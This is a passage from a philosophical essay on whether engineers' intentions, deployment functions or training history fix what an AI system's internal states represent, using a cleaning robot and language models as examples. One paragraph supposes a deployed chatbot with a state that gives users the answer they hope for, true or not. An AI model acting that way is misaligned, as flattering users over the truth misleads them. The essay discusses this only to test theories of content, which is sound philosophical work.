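| The patch is bare, but a visitor likes the look of the robot and buys one | −1, so X is false | −1, so X is false | A sale, so X is true |

In the first row, the robot has found what it went for, but X is false because nobody saw. In the last row, it has driven 10 metres for nothing, but X is true. If the company went bankrupt, no trip could lead to a sale, so from then on every robot it had ever sold would be wrong whenever it went to collect dust. There is also no reason to stop at sales, since the engineers want sales so that they can keep their jobs, and one of them wants to keep her job so that she can pay for a boat.

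We can remove the absurdity by restricting X's content to the part of the success condition that the engineers' own beliefs don't cover. The engineers expect the trip to help sales only because they believe that clean floors please owners and that pleased owners recommend the robot. The trip leads to a sale in the way they planned if they are right about this and there is enough dirt on the patch. Whyte's theory already divides a success condition among several beliefs, and we can do the same here. The part about owners and recommendations belongs to the engineers' belief, which leaves X with the part about dirt.

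But the intended-reward version already gave us this result. Once restricted, the further goal explains why the engineers wanted the robot to find dirt, but it isn't part of what X is about. Cappelen and Dever similarly conclude that a bank's overarching goal gives the reason for its lending rule's content but does not set that content. A further goal might still help with borderline cases. If the engineers never considered whether fallen pine needles count as dirt, their wish to please owners is some evidence of what they would have said.

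### Who comes closest to holding the view

The full account seems to have no declared defender. Several writers have defended parts of it or views close to it.

In their chapter on predication (describing something as being a certain way), Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose: the designers' intentions, the system's own survival, or the larger whole that the people and the AI form. For the cleaning robot, the first would make its purpose cleaning floors. The second would make its purpose staying in service, and X might then be about whatever stops the owner from throwing the robot away. On the third, the purpose would belong to the household and the robot as a unit. Cappelen and Dever choose none of the three. *How Systems Treat Intent* similarly lists the goals a system may act on as the user's, its own, or one that we attribute to the pair, with the user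 in place of the engineers.

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) goes further and argues that designers' intentions supply meaning. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces sentences that can be true or false because its designers built it to give true answers to questions, and they succeeded. He compares it to his thermostat, which displays a temperature of 70.3 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth because it works as its makers designed it to. An accidental duplicate of the language model, which nobody had designed or trained on human writing, would not state truths.

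Wheeler's claim is about the sentences a machine produces, and he thinks their truth doesn't depend on whether the machine understands anything. His designers want those sentences to be true, so their intention already concerns meaning and truth. The robot's engineers only want clean floors, and the designer account has to explain how that desire could give the robot a state that is true or false.

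The nearest current defence is a conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026). It proposes that an AI system has the function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training rewarded it for something else, such as predicting the next word. The abstract applies the same idea to a system's internal components, and so to what they represent. But it covers representation in general, and does not discuss belief or define content by the satisfaction of desires. It also gives the reward no special role. If a museum bought the cleaning robot to entertain children, this proposal would take the museum's purpose into account, whereas the designer account would still use the engineers' purpose in writing the reward.

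The general outlook behind the designer account is more widespread. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which offers a method for explaining the behaviour of opaque agents, treats desires as an observer's hypotheses about that behaviour. It adds that when such a hypothesis fits, the cause is often something in the design, such as the reward function. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) maintains that people set the purposes of AI systems from outside, but concludes from this that the systems are tools rather than agents. A defender of the designer account would need to accept the premise but reject the conclusion, at least if only agents can have beliefs.

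### What the account has in its favour

The designer account gives states fairly determinate contents and allows them to be wrong. Suppose speckled tiles activate X as reliably as dust does, so the disjunction problem arises again. Driving 10 metres to a clean speckled tile earns a reward of −1 and leaves the floor no cleaner, so X is false when a tile activates it, on both the written-reward and the intended-reward versions. X would still be false in these cases if the robot worked in a house full of speckled tiles and was wrong nine times out of ten, because the standard of success does not depend on how often the robot meets it.

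Many rival theories take this standard from an agent's evolutionary or learning history. Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that such theories face a persistent tension between giving the agent's states determinate contents and leaving room for misrepresentation. The designer account uses history only to identify the relevant desire, and takes the standard from what that desire is for. The content can't be more definite than the desire. If the engineers' desires leave it open whether pine needles are dirt, then on the intended-reward version it is also open whether X is true of a patch of pine needles.

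The account also avoids the circle in Whyte's theory. The engineers' desire for clean floors has its content whether or not the robot believes anything, so we can use it to define the robot's beliefs. But the account explains the content of a machine's states only by assuming that people's states already have content, and it needs another theory to explain the content of people's states.

The designer account does not require the machine to want anything, which matters most for the cleaning robot. Some machines, though, may have desires of their own that could fix what they believe. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and that store their goals as sentences in a memory file. One of these began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and a stored goal of that kind is a reasonable candidate for a desire of the agent's own. The robot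 has no such file, but Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning is the kind of process that gives rise to goals in the system itself. If he is right, the robot's own goals could differ from what the engineers want. Suppose training had given the robot the goal of filling its dustbin. Swallowing a sock would then serve the robot's goal but not the engineers', and a defender of the designer account would have to explain why the engineers' goal is the one that fixes what the robot believes.

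## Can engineers' intentions give content to states they never designed?

The cleaning robot's engineers wrote its reward function, but they did not design X, the state that sends the robot to certain patches of floor. If their intentions give X its content, an intention about the whole robot must somehow apply to a part that none of them had in mind.

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about the functions of tools and machines. A thing's function is what it is supposed to do, whether or not it does it. A toaster that burns everything is still for making toast. A family of theories called teleosemantics explains content in terms of function. On the standard versions, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. (Roughly, a state carries information about dirt if dirt is more likely when the state is active.) So if X has the function of carrying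 information about dirt, it represents dirt, and it misrepresents when a clean tile activates it.

### What makes a thing a hammer

The simplest theory is that a thing's function is whatever somebody intends it to do. Karen Neander (whose 1991 paper is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on artifacts) held that a thing has a function if its designer believes or hopes it will have a certain effect and selects it for that purpose. On this view, a woman who knocks in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel the function of a hammer.

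Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, objects that it would take magic for a maker's goals to pass into an inanimate object. But a defender of the theory need not suppose this. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a baby, and nothing passes into her. A hammer's function could likewise consist in its relation to people.

Eaton also points out that people often make useful things by accident. Teflon came from a failed attempt at a new refrigerant, and popsicles from a fruit drink that Frank Epperson left out on a freezing night with a stick in it. The theory can allow for this if Epperson gave the frozen drink its function when he saw what it was good for. But he had to notice the frozen drink first, and the engineers never noticed X.

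Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas ask for more than an intention. On their theory, a designer gives a thing its function by making a plan for its use and communicating the plan to users. She must also be able to justify the claim that the plan will work, which takes knowledge of what the thing's physical properties do. This condition prevents wishful thinking from creating functions. If hope were enough, a charm that someone carved to ensure fertility would have the function of ensuring fertility. (Some philosophers find that acceptable, since it is hard to say what else the charm is for.)

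Ruth Millikan explains what a thing is for mainly by its history. A can opener is for opening cans because people copied earlier can openers that opened cans. Philosophers call such functions etiological. A new invention has no such history, so Millikan adds what she calls derived proper functions. Her example from biology is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever been before. Evolution selected the mechanism that produced the shade, though not the shade itself, and the mechanism's function is to match the animal to its surroundings. The new shade's function is therefore to hide the chameleon where it is sitting. Millikan thinks human intentions also have a function, which is to bring about what people intend. If an inventor sets out to make a can opener, the result is supposed to open cans, even if it works in a completely new way or does not work at all.

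Millikan's theory comes closest to giving X a function. The engineers set up a training process to produce whatever inner states would get the floor clean, and it produced X, much as the chameleon's skin produced a new brown. But the chameleon's mechanism is supposed to match the surroundings, which settles what the new shade should correspond to on a brown branch, while the training process is only supposed to raise the reward. That may give X the function of helping to clean the floor, but it doesn't settle what X should correspond to, which is what matters for its content.

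### Parts that nobody understood

The philosopher Clint Hurshman denies that a state like X could get a function from engineers' intentions. In "Do opaque algorithms have functions?" (2024), he argues that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how an opaque network's components work. A toaster's designer included the spring because they knew it would lift the bread, whereas the robot's engineers have no beliefs about X.

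Hurshman's argument is about functions, but if content also depended on function, his condition would have an odd result. Suppose X sends the robot to a clean speckled tile on Monday, and on Tuesday the engineers look inside the network, discover what X does and decide to keep it. If X has no function until somebody has beliefs about it, it had none on Monday, so the trip to the tile involved no misrepresentation. The same trip on Wednesday would involve misrepresentation, though nothing in the robot had changed.

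*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, the conference abstract that comes nearest to defending the designer account, replies to Hurshman. The abstract is unsigned, but its author is probably Iwan Williams of Copenhagen. PhilEvents lists a talk by Williams with nearly the same title, "Doing without historical functions in representational explanations of AI", at the *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems* in November 2026.

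The abstract defines a system's *deployment function* as what people design, deploy or use it to do. A component has the deployment function of doing something if doing it contributes to the deployment function of the whole system, even if nobody has any beliefs about the component. The abstract gives the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not and could not have known this. According to the abstract, the minerals still had the function of forming those plates, because doing so contributed to what the Romans wanted the concrete for.

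The example is a good one because such ignorance is very common. The environmental philosopher Steven Vogel thinks that building anything requires "black boxes all the way down", meaning processes that the builder neither designs nor understands. If a part had no function until its maker knew how it worked, many parts of useful things would have had no function until modern chemistry.

Still, people who agree that the plates have a function may mean only that the plates explain why the concrete lasts. Robert Cummins similarly held that a part's function is the causal role it plays in a larger system. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives the example of a spam filter within an email system. Having a causal role doesn't mean that a part is supposed to play it, so if X stopped responding to dust and began responding to shadows, its role would simply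 have changed.

The abstract therefore requires a norm, a standard that a component can fail to meet. Deployment functions are meant to provide one. The robot is still supposed to clean floors, and an X that responds to shadows no longer makes its usual contribution to that.

Under the definition, a component has a function if it contributes to the system's purpose. An X that responds only to shadows contributes nothing, so, read literally, the definition gives it no function, even though it should count as failing at one. One could say that X has the function because it used to contribute, but that would bring back the history that the account was meant to avoid. It seems better to look at other robots of the same model. If X helps to clean the floor in most of them, then the X that responds only to shadows is faulty. This would work for a mass-produced robot, but not for a single prototype.

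Occasional lapses cause less trouble, and they allow for misrepresentation, which is the abstract's second requirement. X usually helps by carrying information about dust. When a speckled tile triggers X, X fails to do this and so misrepresents.

The third requirement is relevance to what interpretability researchers explain when they study the insides of trained networks. According to the abstract, they describe components as representing things in order to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. They are interested in what people use a model for now, which may differ from the task it was trained on. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) similarly connects parts to purposes, arguing that to assess whether a network fulfils its function, one has to take it apart and find what each component contributes.

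Yet researchers who want to predict failures also need to describe states that contribute only to failure. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, and the network contains a state that becomes active when a user hopes for a particular answer and makes the chatbot give that answer, whether or not it is true. A researcher would naturally say that the state represents what the user hopes to hear, and this would help her predict the chatbot's mistakes. But the state does not help the chatbot answer factual questions, so it has no deployment function and, on this account, represents nothing. The company may also want to please its users, in which case the state would contribute to that goal, but there could be other states that make the answers worse without pleasing anyone.

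The designer account does give the chatbot's state a content. The company wants correct answers, and giving the answer the user hopes for would satisfy the company if that answer were true. On this account, the state therefore represents that the answer is true. This is hardly better, because it makes the state an often mistaken view about the world, when the state looks like a reliable sign of what the user wants.

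### New owners and rival users

Users can give a system its deployment function, so a new user may change what its states represent. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) discusses the bent metal strip inside a thermostat. The strip has the function of measuring temperature because somebody put it there to do that. It seems to lose this function if people use the thermostat for something else.

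Suppose a family sells its cleaning robot to an allergy researcher who wants samples of household dust with no sugar in them. X is true of a patch of spilled sugar on Friday but false of an identical patch on Saturday, after the sale. A new use changes X's content only if it changes what counts as success or failure. If a school bought the robot to show pupils how a machine finds dust, X would still help by registering dust, and it would still be mistaken when a speckled tile triggered it.

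This flexibility is harmless in a dial that people read, but strange in a belief. A sheepdog sold to a film company presumably still believes the same things about sheep. The robot's states may depend on other people's purposes because the robot, unlike the dog, has no wants of its own. That would explain the difference, but it would also make X look less like a belief.

The designer account avoids the change by keeping to the desire behind the reward. *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (Koslicki 2023) describes similar theories, on which an artifact is what its original author intended it to be. Philosophers disagree about how long a maker's authority lasts. Paul Bloom holds that flatirons would not become doorstops even if people used every one of them to hold a door open. Hilary Kornblith thinks the users' understanding seems decisive once people no longer use a kind of artifact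 as its makers intended. If the robot spent ten years collecting samples in the laboratory and its engineers forgot about it, on the designer account we would still judge X by what they had wanted.

Two people may also use a system for opposed purposes at the same time. An email company runs a filter to keep out junk. A spammer opens an account with the company and sends herself trial messages to learn which wordings the filter will catch. One trial is an innocent message about a school fair. It activates a state that usually responds to junk, and the filter sends it to the junk folder. The company would call this a mistake, but the spammer has learned what she wanted to know. Since the filter has both deployment functions, the same state simultaneously misrepresents the message as junk and correctly represents it as one the filter will catch.

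We could say that the state is wrong for the company and right for the spammer, just as a chalk mark on a gate may mean one thing to a gardener and another to a burglar. But we don't ordinarily think a person's belief is true for one onlooker and false for another. On the designer account, only the company's verdict counts, and it is a single verdict at least if everyone behind the filter wanted the same thing.

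### One job, several contents

Even when there is only one purpose, a component can contribute to it under several descriptions. The Roman minerals helped harbour walls last by forming plates and by stopping cracks, and we can accept both as functions. But we have to choose between possible contents for a state, because different contents make it true on different occasions.

When X is active, the camera image probably contains specks, the floor is probably dusty, and people have probably walked there recently. The definition of a component's function rules out footsteps as X's content, because X doesn't help by carrying information about them. A patch that people had crossed without leaving any dirt would not need cleaning. Specks are harder to rule out, because X detects dust by way of them. Saying that X helps by registering specks is as correct as saying that it helps by registering dust.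 But on a clean speckled tile, X is true if it represents specks and false if it represents dust.

We can use success semantics to choose between them, because driving to specks that are not dust achieves nothing that people want. The designer account includes this test, so it is more definite than an account based on deployment functions alone.

### A new name for Robespierre

The engineers at least had dirt in mind, even if they never thought of X. But a trained system may deal with things that none of its engineers considered, and language models provide some striking examples.

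Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with the idea that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, passes on what people have written but has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because a causal chain connects it to an author who wrote about him. It would still refer to him if the original had blown into a faulty copier and been copied by accident. They call the copy's meaning derivative, but it does not depend on anyone intending to make that copy.

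New sentences can have derivative meaning as well. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that randomly replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the words and the way they fit together come from human writing. If a program chose every word separately at random and happened to print the same sentence, the result would be more like marks the wind made in sand. Lederman and Mahowald think today's language models inherit meaning in the first way, since the models learned to produce intelligible text from intelligible text that people wrote, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

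New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a name for them and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But nobody in the training data used it for him, so no chain of copying could have given it that reference. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a picture with typed characters and names its parts, which would not have existed until the model drew them.

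If the model has no intentions, somebody else's must explain what the new names refer to. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- People who rate a model's answers in training push it towards human goals. However, models that have had no such feedback also produce apparently meaningful text.
- The user may intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
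- Readers may give the name its reference by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it risks finding meaning in too many places. If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn something from it, but the frogs would not be speaking English.

The remaining candidate is the intentions of the people who made the model. A very precise thermometer may show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. The reading still refers to that temperature, because the maker had a general intention covering every reading. Wheeler, who also relies on designers' intentions, gives the example of himself and his son, who are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either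 man in mind.

The robot's engineers also had a general intention, something like "find whatever works". The thermometer's maker and the bank each had a rule connecting symbols with things before any particular symbol appeared. A reading of 70.3 stands for 70.3 degrees, and "Samuel" stands for whichever Samuel filled in the form. But "find whatever works" only provides a way to judge results. Without success semantics, it doesn't connect a state with a condition in the world. The general intention therefore covers X only if success semantics is true and still holds when the desires belong to somebody else.

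With that assumption, the engineers' intention can give states contents that the engineers could not put into words. Cappelen and Dever's *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) explores the possibility that AI systems have contents unlike any of ours. Their earlier book discusses SkinVision, a network that estimates the chance that a mole is malignant. A character in the book's dialogue suggests that when the program prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", the programmer is speaking, because she supplied the words. However, she supplied no words for the network's internal states.

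Suppose one of those states responds to a combination of textures that no doctor has a name for. If it raises the estimate by itself, its content according to success semantics is that the mole is malignant, because that is the condition under which raising the estimate gives the designers what they want. If it raises the estimate only together with other states, its content is whatever else must be true, in addition to what those states represent, for the mole to be malignant. There may be no word for that content, but the designers' wish for correct diagnoses can still determine it, just as the Romans' wish for lasting walls gave a function to plates they could not have imagined.

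Names are more difficult. The user wanted true facts about a real person, and the designers wanted their model to provide them. The text about Marion Starlight would satisfy them all if any real person did the things it describes. Their intentions therefore give the text the content that somebody did those things, but don't make it refer to Robespierre. Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If the text had mentioned only what the two men had in common, the success condition would not have distinguished between them.

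Requiring the facts to be true of the person the model picked assumes that the model picked someone, and the designers' intention does not explain how it could. Lederman and Mahowald observe that the puzzle would disappear if the model had its own intention to refer to Robespierre, and they count this as some evidence that language models have intentions. X does not raise the same problem, because its content is that there is dirt at a certain place, and that place is where X makes the robot drive.

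Lederman and Mahowald's own objection to relying on the makers applies more directly to the robot. Suppose Team A creates a language model to measure how probable sentences are, and Team B creates the same model to use as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald think it would be odd if only Team B's model produced meaningful text. The designer account has a similar consequence for the two identical robots that drove over the sugar, since it makes X true in one and false in the other. The people who wrote the training text are an obvious alternative source of meaning for the two language models. Nobody wrote X, but the two robots had exactly the same training, which might give X the same content in both.

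## Does training fix the content without help from intentions?

On the main rival to the designer account, the engineers' intentions explain why they ran the training but play no part in fixing what X is about. During training, the robot's network changed a little after every trip, and the changes that led the robot to dusty patches lasted because reaching those patches earned reward. On the rival view, this history is enough to make X about dust.

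This version of teleosemantics relies on etiological functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping it, and nobody had to intend this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of such theories generally take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, by natural selection or some other natural process of selection. A learning algorithm also selects, but engineers decide what it rewards, so one might think their reasons matter too.

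### Two laboratories

Suppose one laboratory wants clean floors and uses the weight of what passes the sensor as a stand-in for dirt. Another, at a pest-control company, wants to catch carpet beetle larvae, which live in household dust, so it uses the same weight as a stand-in for larvae. The reward code, the training and the resulting robots happen to be identical, as they were for the two teams whose robots drove over the sugar. Every dusty patch in the training rooms contains larvae.

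Both robots then go to work in houses that have dust but no beetles. X becomes active, and each robot drives to a patch of dust and vacuums it up. If X is about whatever the engineers meant the code to reward, it is true in the first robot and false in the second. Yet the second robot has never been able to tell dust with larvae from dust without them.

The case supports an argument against the designer account:

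1. The two robots had exactly the same training, and they now work in exactly the same surroundings.
2. What a trained state is about depends only on what the state does, on its surroundings and on what happened in training.
3. Therefore, X has the same content in both robots.

A defender of the designer account could accept this conclusion by adopting the written-reward version of the account. The code is the same in both laboratories, so on that version X is about grams at the sensor in both robots. But then the engineers' desires make no difference, and the designer account is the same as the rival view. Anyone who wants the intentions to matter has to reject the second premise.

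One could reject it by pointing out that other people can affect what somebody believes, as doctors' use of the word "arthritis" did for Burge's patient. But the patient is trying to use the doctors' word, and would presumably accept their correction. The robot has no comparable relation to the pest-control company. It would go on collecting dust whatever the company told it about beetles.

The defender can also argue that a selection process includes the purpose for which somebody set it up, but animal training suggests otherwise. Suppose two people each train a pigeon to peck at a red light by rewarding it with grain, one for a circus act and the other to study eyesight. Nobody would conclude that the pigeons have different beliefs about the light. But a pigeon wants the grain, so its own desire can provide the standard of success without the trainer's aims. The robot may want nothing,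 so the comparison helps the rival view only if training can give the robot something that sets a standard of success, as the pigeon's hunger does.

### The bird and the red pellets

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed an influential theory of how learning can give content to an internal state. Feser (2010) explains its starting point with a doorbell. If a fault makes the bell ring by itself, we call the ring a mistake because the bell's function is to signal that someone is at the door, and we gave it that function.

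Dretske thought that some states have such functions without getting them from people. As *The Nature of Consciousness* describes his view, people are the source of the functions of maps and gauges, while natural systems of representation have functions of their own. Learning is one way to acquire them. Butlin gives three conditions that, on Dretske's theory, a piece of behaviour must meet to count as an action:

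- Internal states of a certain type are correlated with some feature of the environment.
- The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in those states.
- It learns this partly because the states are correlated with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some of them and finds them good to eat, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. Before this, the state only carried information about red pellets, but now the bird uses it as a sign of them, and Dretske is willing to say that the bird believes there are red pellets in front of it. If a red bead later puts the bird in the same state, the bird has made a mistake.

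X seems to meet the conditions too. A pattern of activity in the network correlated with dust, the robot learned to drive to the patch when the pattern occurred, and it learned this because there was usually something there for the sensor to register. We can describe all of this without mentioning what anybody wanted the robot for.

Dretske had a general reason for leaving other people's attitudes out of an explanation of thought. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes an essay in which he says that such an explanation should be like a recipe, and that a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient. Using the attitudes of others to explain a thought would be making "one person's candy out of another person's candy". The designer account does this when it explains a robot's belief by the engineers' desires. Dretske's complaint would be decisive if the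 account were meant to explain what thought is in general. It is weaker against an account of machines alone, which can take the engineers' attitudes as given, just as someone can learn to make fudge brownies without learning to make fudge.

Dretske (1993) answered no to the question in his title, *Can intelligence be artificial?* According to Butlin, Dretske held that genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning, and that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this strange because Dretske's own book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) mentions learning in artificial neural networks.

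The claim makes sense for a program written by hand. If a programmer connects a camera signal to the wheels because she knows that the signal indicates dust, her knowledge explains the connection, and the machine has learned nothing. But although people built the cleaning robot's body and wrote its learning algorithm, the robot learned the connection between X and driving from what happened on thousands of trips.

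Copied networks are a harder case for Dretske. If a factory installs the trained network in 1,000 new robots, they will drive to dust on their first day, though none of them has learned to. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) questions his assumption that a system has to acquire a representational state by interacting with its environment. The paper distinguishes acquiring a state that represents something from already having a state that comes to represent something, and suggests that we could load a machine in advance with states "destined" to represent particular things. One could also say that the copied X represents dust from the start, since the factory copied the network because of what it did in the first robot. This would be like a bird inheriting a response that helped its ancestors.

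Butlin reports that Dennett raised a related question in 1991, asking why the connection must come from learning when evolution or design might have produced it. The easy answer is that otherwise thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, though he grants Dretske's requirement that the connection be learned. If design were enough, the rival view would lose much of its advantage, since a designed connection exists because of what the designer meant it to do.

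### Does training give the robot a goal?

Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it received a picture, gave a probability to each category, and then adjusted its connections using the correct label. It may well have developed a pattern of activity that correlates with pandas and makes it answer "panda", and it would have developed this pattern because of the correlation. If so, AlexNet meets all three conditions. Yet it doesn't pursue anything, and Butlin concludes that it isn't an agent.

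AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct output for each input. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct output, and to do well a system may have to take an action that brings little reward now but leads to a state where it can get more. Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system produces it for the sake of such later results.

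He explains how this can come about with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a value estimate, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After each step, it calculates

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The algorithm then corrects Q(s, a) by some fraction of this difference.

Suppose the cleaning robot is in a corridor with a 1-gram crumb beside it. If it sucks up the crumb, it gets a reward of 1 and the trip ends. If it drives 10 metres to the bedroom door instead, it gets a reward of −1. From there, it can drive another 10 metres to a patch with 5 grams of dust, which gives a reward of 5 − 1 = 4 and ends the trip. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the algorithm corrects each estimate by half the difference.

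On the first trip to the bedroom, the result for entering it is −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1, so the estimate falls from 0 to −0.5. The robot then drives to the patch, and the estimate for driving there rises from 0 to 2. On the second trip, the result for entering the bedroom is −1 + 0.9 × 2 − (−0.5) = 1.3, so the estimate rises by 0.65 to 0.15. The table continues the calculation for four trips.

| After trip | Estimate for entering the bedroom | Estimate for driving to the patch |
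|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 3.75 |

The crumb is worth 1, so by the end of the fourth trip the estimates favour the bedroom, even though entering it has always brought a reward of −1. The robot now enters the bedroom because of what it can get there later.

Butlin uses this difference to separate functions from goals. Any feature that feedback preserves because of its effects can acquire a function, so AlexNet's panda pattern and X both have one. A goal belongs to a whole system and arises only when the learning process uses information about how actions lead to later situations in order to get more reward. On this account, the robot has the goal of getting more reward over a trip. It keeps that goal after the engineers switch off learning because its actions still result from the same process.

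Butlin's paper is about agency and does not apply this idea to content, but the robot's own goal, as he describes it, could serve as the desire that success semantics needs. If we use that goal in place of the engineers' desire, X has the same content as on the written-reward version, and has it in both laboratories' robots.

A defender of the designer account can reply that a goal of this sort isn't much like a desire. Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. The robot's goal, which comes from its history, is only a standard, as is the engineers' desire. Still, the robot's goal is more closely connected to what the robot does. The pest-control company's interest in larvae explains why it wrote the reward function, but the network would have been the same if the company had written that function for any other reason.

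Imitation is a harder case for the rival view. Suppose the engineers record everything the first robot does and use supervised learning to train a cheaper robot to do the same. The second robot drives to the same patches, guided by a state very like X. Butlin would say that this imitator is not an agent and has no goals, because it did not learn from the results of its actions. Its state still has the function of helping it match the recorded actions, which suggests that the state is about what the first robot would do rather than about dust. On the designer account, the state is about dust in both robots, since the engineers wanted clean floors from both. This seems the more natural description of a machine that goes to dust and sucks it up.

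### How a chatbot might be about the world

A cleaning robot has contact with floors, but a language model learns from text, so it is less obvious how training could make its internal states represent anything other than text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a similar problem, for older kinds of AI, to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more symbols.

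Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models can nonetheless have states with "intrinsic meaning", by which they mean content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. They set two conditions for this:

- The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain of causes.
- Selection or learning has given the state the function of carrying that information.

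They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet, because people in touch with the world wrote the text and it reflects what they found there. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because they learned about it from others. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adds evidence from probing, which tests what can be read from a network's internal activity, and argues that this activity carries information about the world.

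The second condition is harder to meet. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word, and it succeeds when its prediction matches the text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts that an indirect link to the world is not unusual, but questions whether a language model has any functions that concern the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is preference fine-tuning. The model answers the same question several times, and people rank the answers by norms such as honesty and helpfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first by reinforcement learning. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, whether "Canberra" is an honest answer depends on Australia, and no longer only on which word tends to come next. Internal states that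 carry information about Australia help the model answer such questions correctly, and training preserves them because they help. A state can have a function and fail to perform it, so the model need not always answer correctly.

Some argue, tentatively, that training on prediction alone may be enough to fix content in some narrow domains. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict moves from records of the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They found patterns inside it that corresponded to whether each square was empty or held one player's disc or the other's. When they changed one of these patterns, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. It had apparently learned to keep track of the game in order to predict moves well. But *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language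 Models?* (2025) points out that a resemblance between a network's states and the world does not by itself give those states content. The network must also use the resemblance to perform its task, as Othello-GPT seems to do when it predicts moves.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a "Swamp LLM", an untrained language model whose random starting values happen to match a trained model's exactly. They hold that its states would lack content because they have no history. Wheeler likewise denied that an accidental duplicate could state truths, but because nobody had designed it. We can use the case of the two laboratories to distinguish these explanations. Both robots have the same history of selection, so Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions give no reason for X to differ.

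Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post about the paper, questions whether this really leaves people out. He compares a language model to a PID controller, a common device that corrects errors in temperature or speed, for example. He argues that people adjust both until they judge the results to be good. The comparison is fair for a controller that an engineer tunes by hand, because she keeps the settings that satisfy her. It does not fit the cleaning robot, because a sensor and a few lines of code score each trip. A chatbot trained on people's rankings is in between, because a program adjusts it but relies on what people thought of the answers.

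### Facts, or what people take to be facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models have trouble meeting the requirement of a selection history. On its account, a model's internal states after the first stage of training represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then shifts what they represent towards human beliefs, as expressed in the text and in people's judgements of the output, rather than towards the world.

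Suppose all the raters wrongly think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They will rank "Sydney" above "Canberra", and training will strengthen whatever makes the model say "Sydney". On most questions the raters are right, so a state that tracks the facts and a state that tracks the raters' opinions will do equally well. Where the two differ, training rewards the state that tracks opinion. If a state's function is what training preserved it for, its function seems to be carrying information about what people believe.

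Cojocariu (2026) similarly argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that a language model's history of selection connects it to the world only through human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also holds that a model's only access to truths about the world is through the people who provide its training text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives a model's makers a larger role still, arguing that the model represents a class of appropriate text that they construct.

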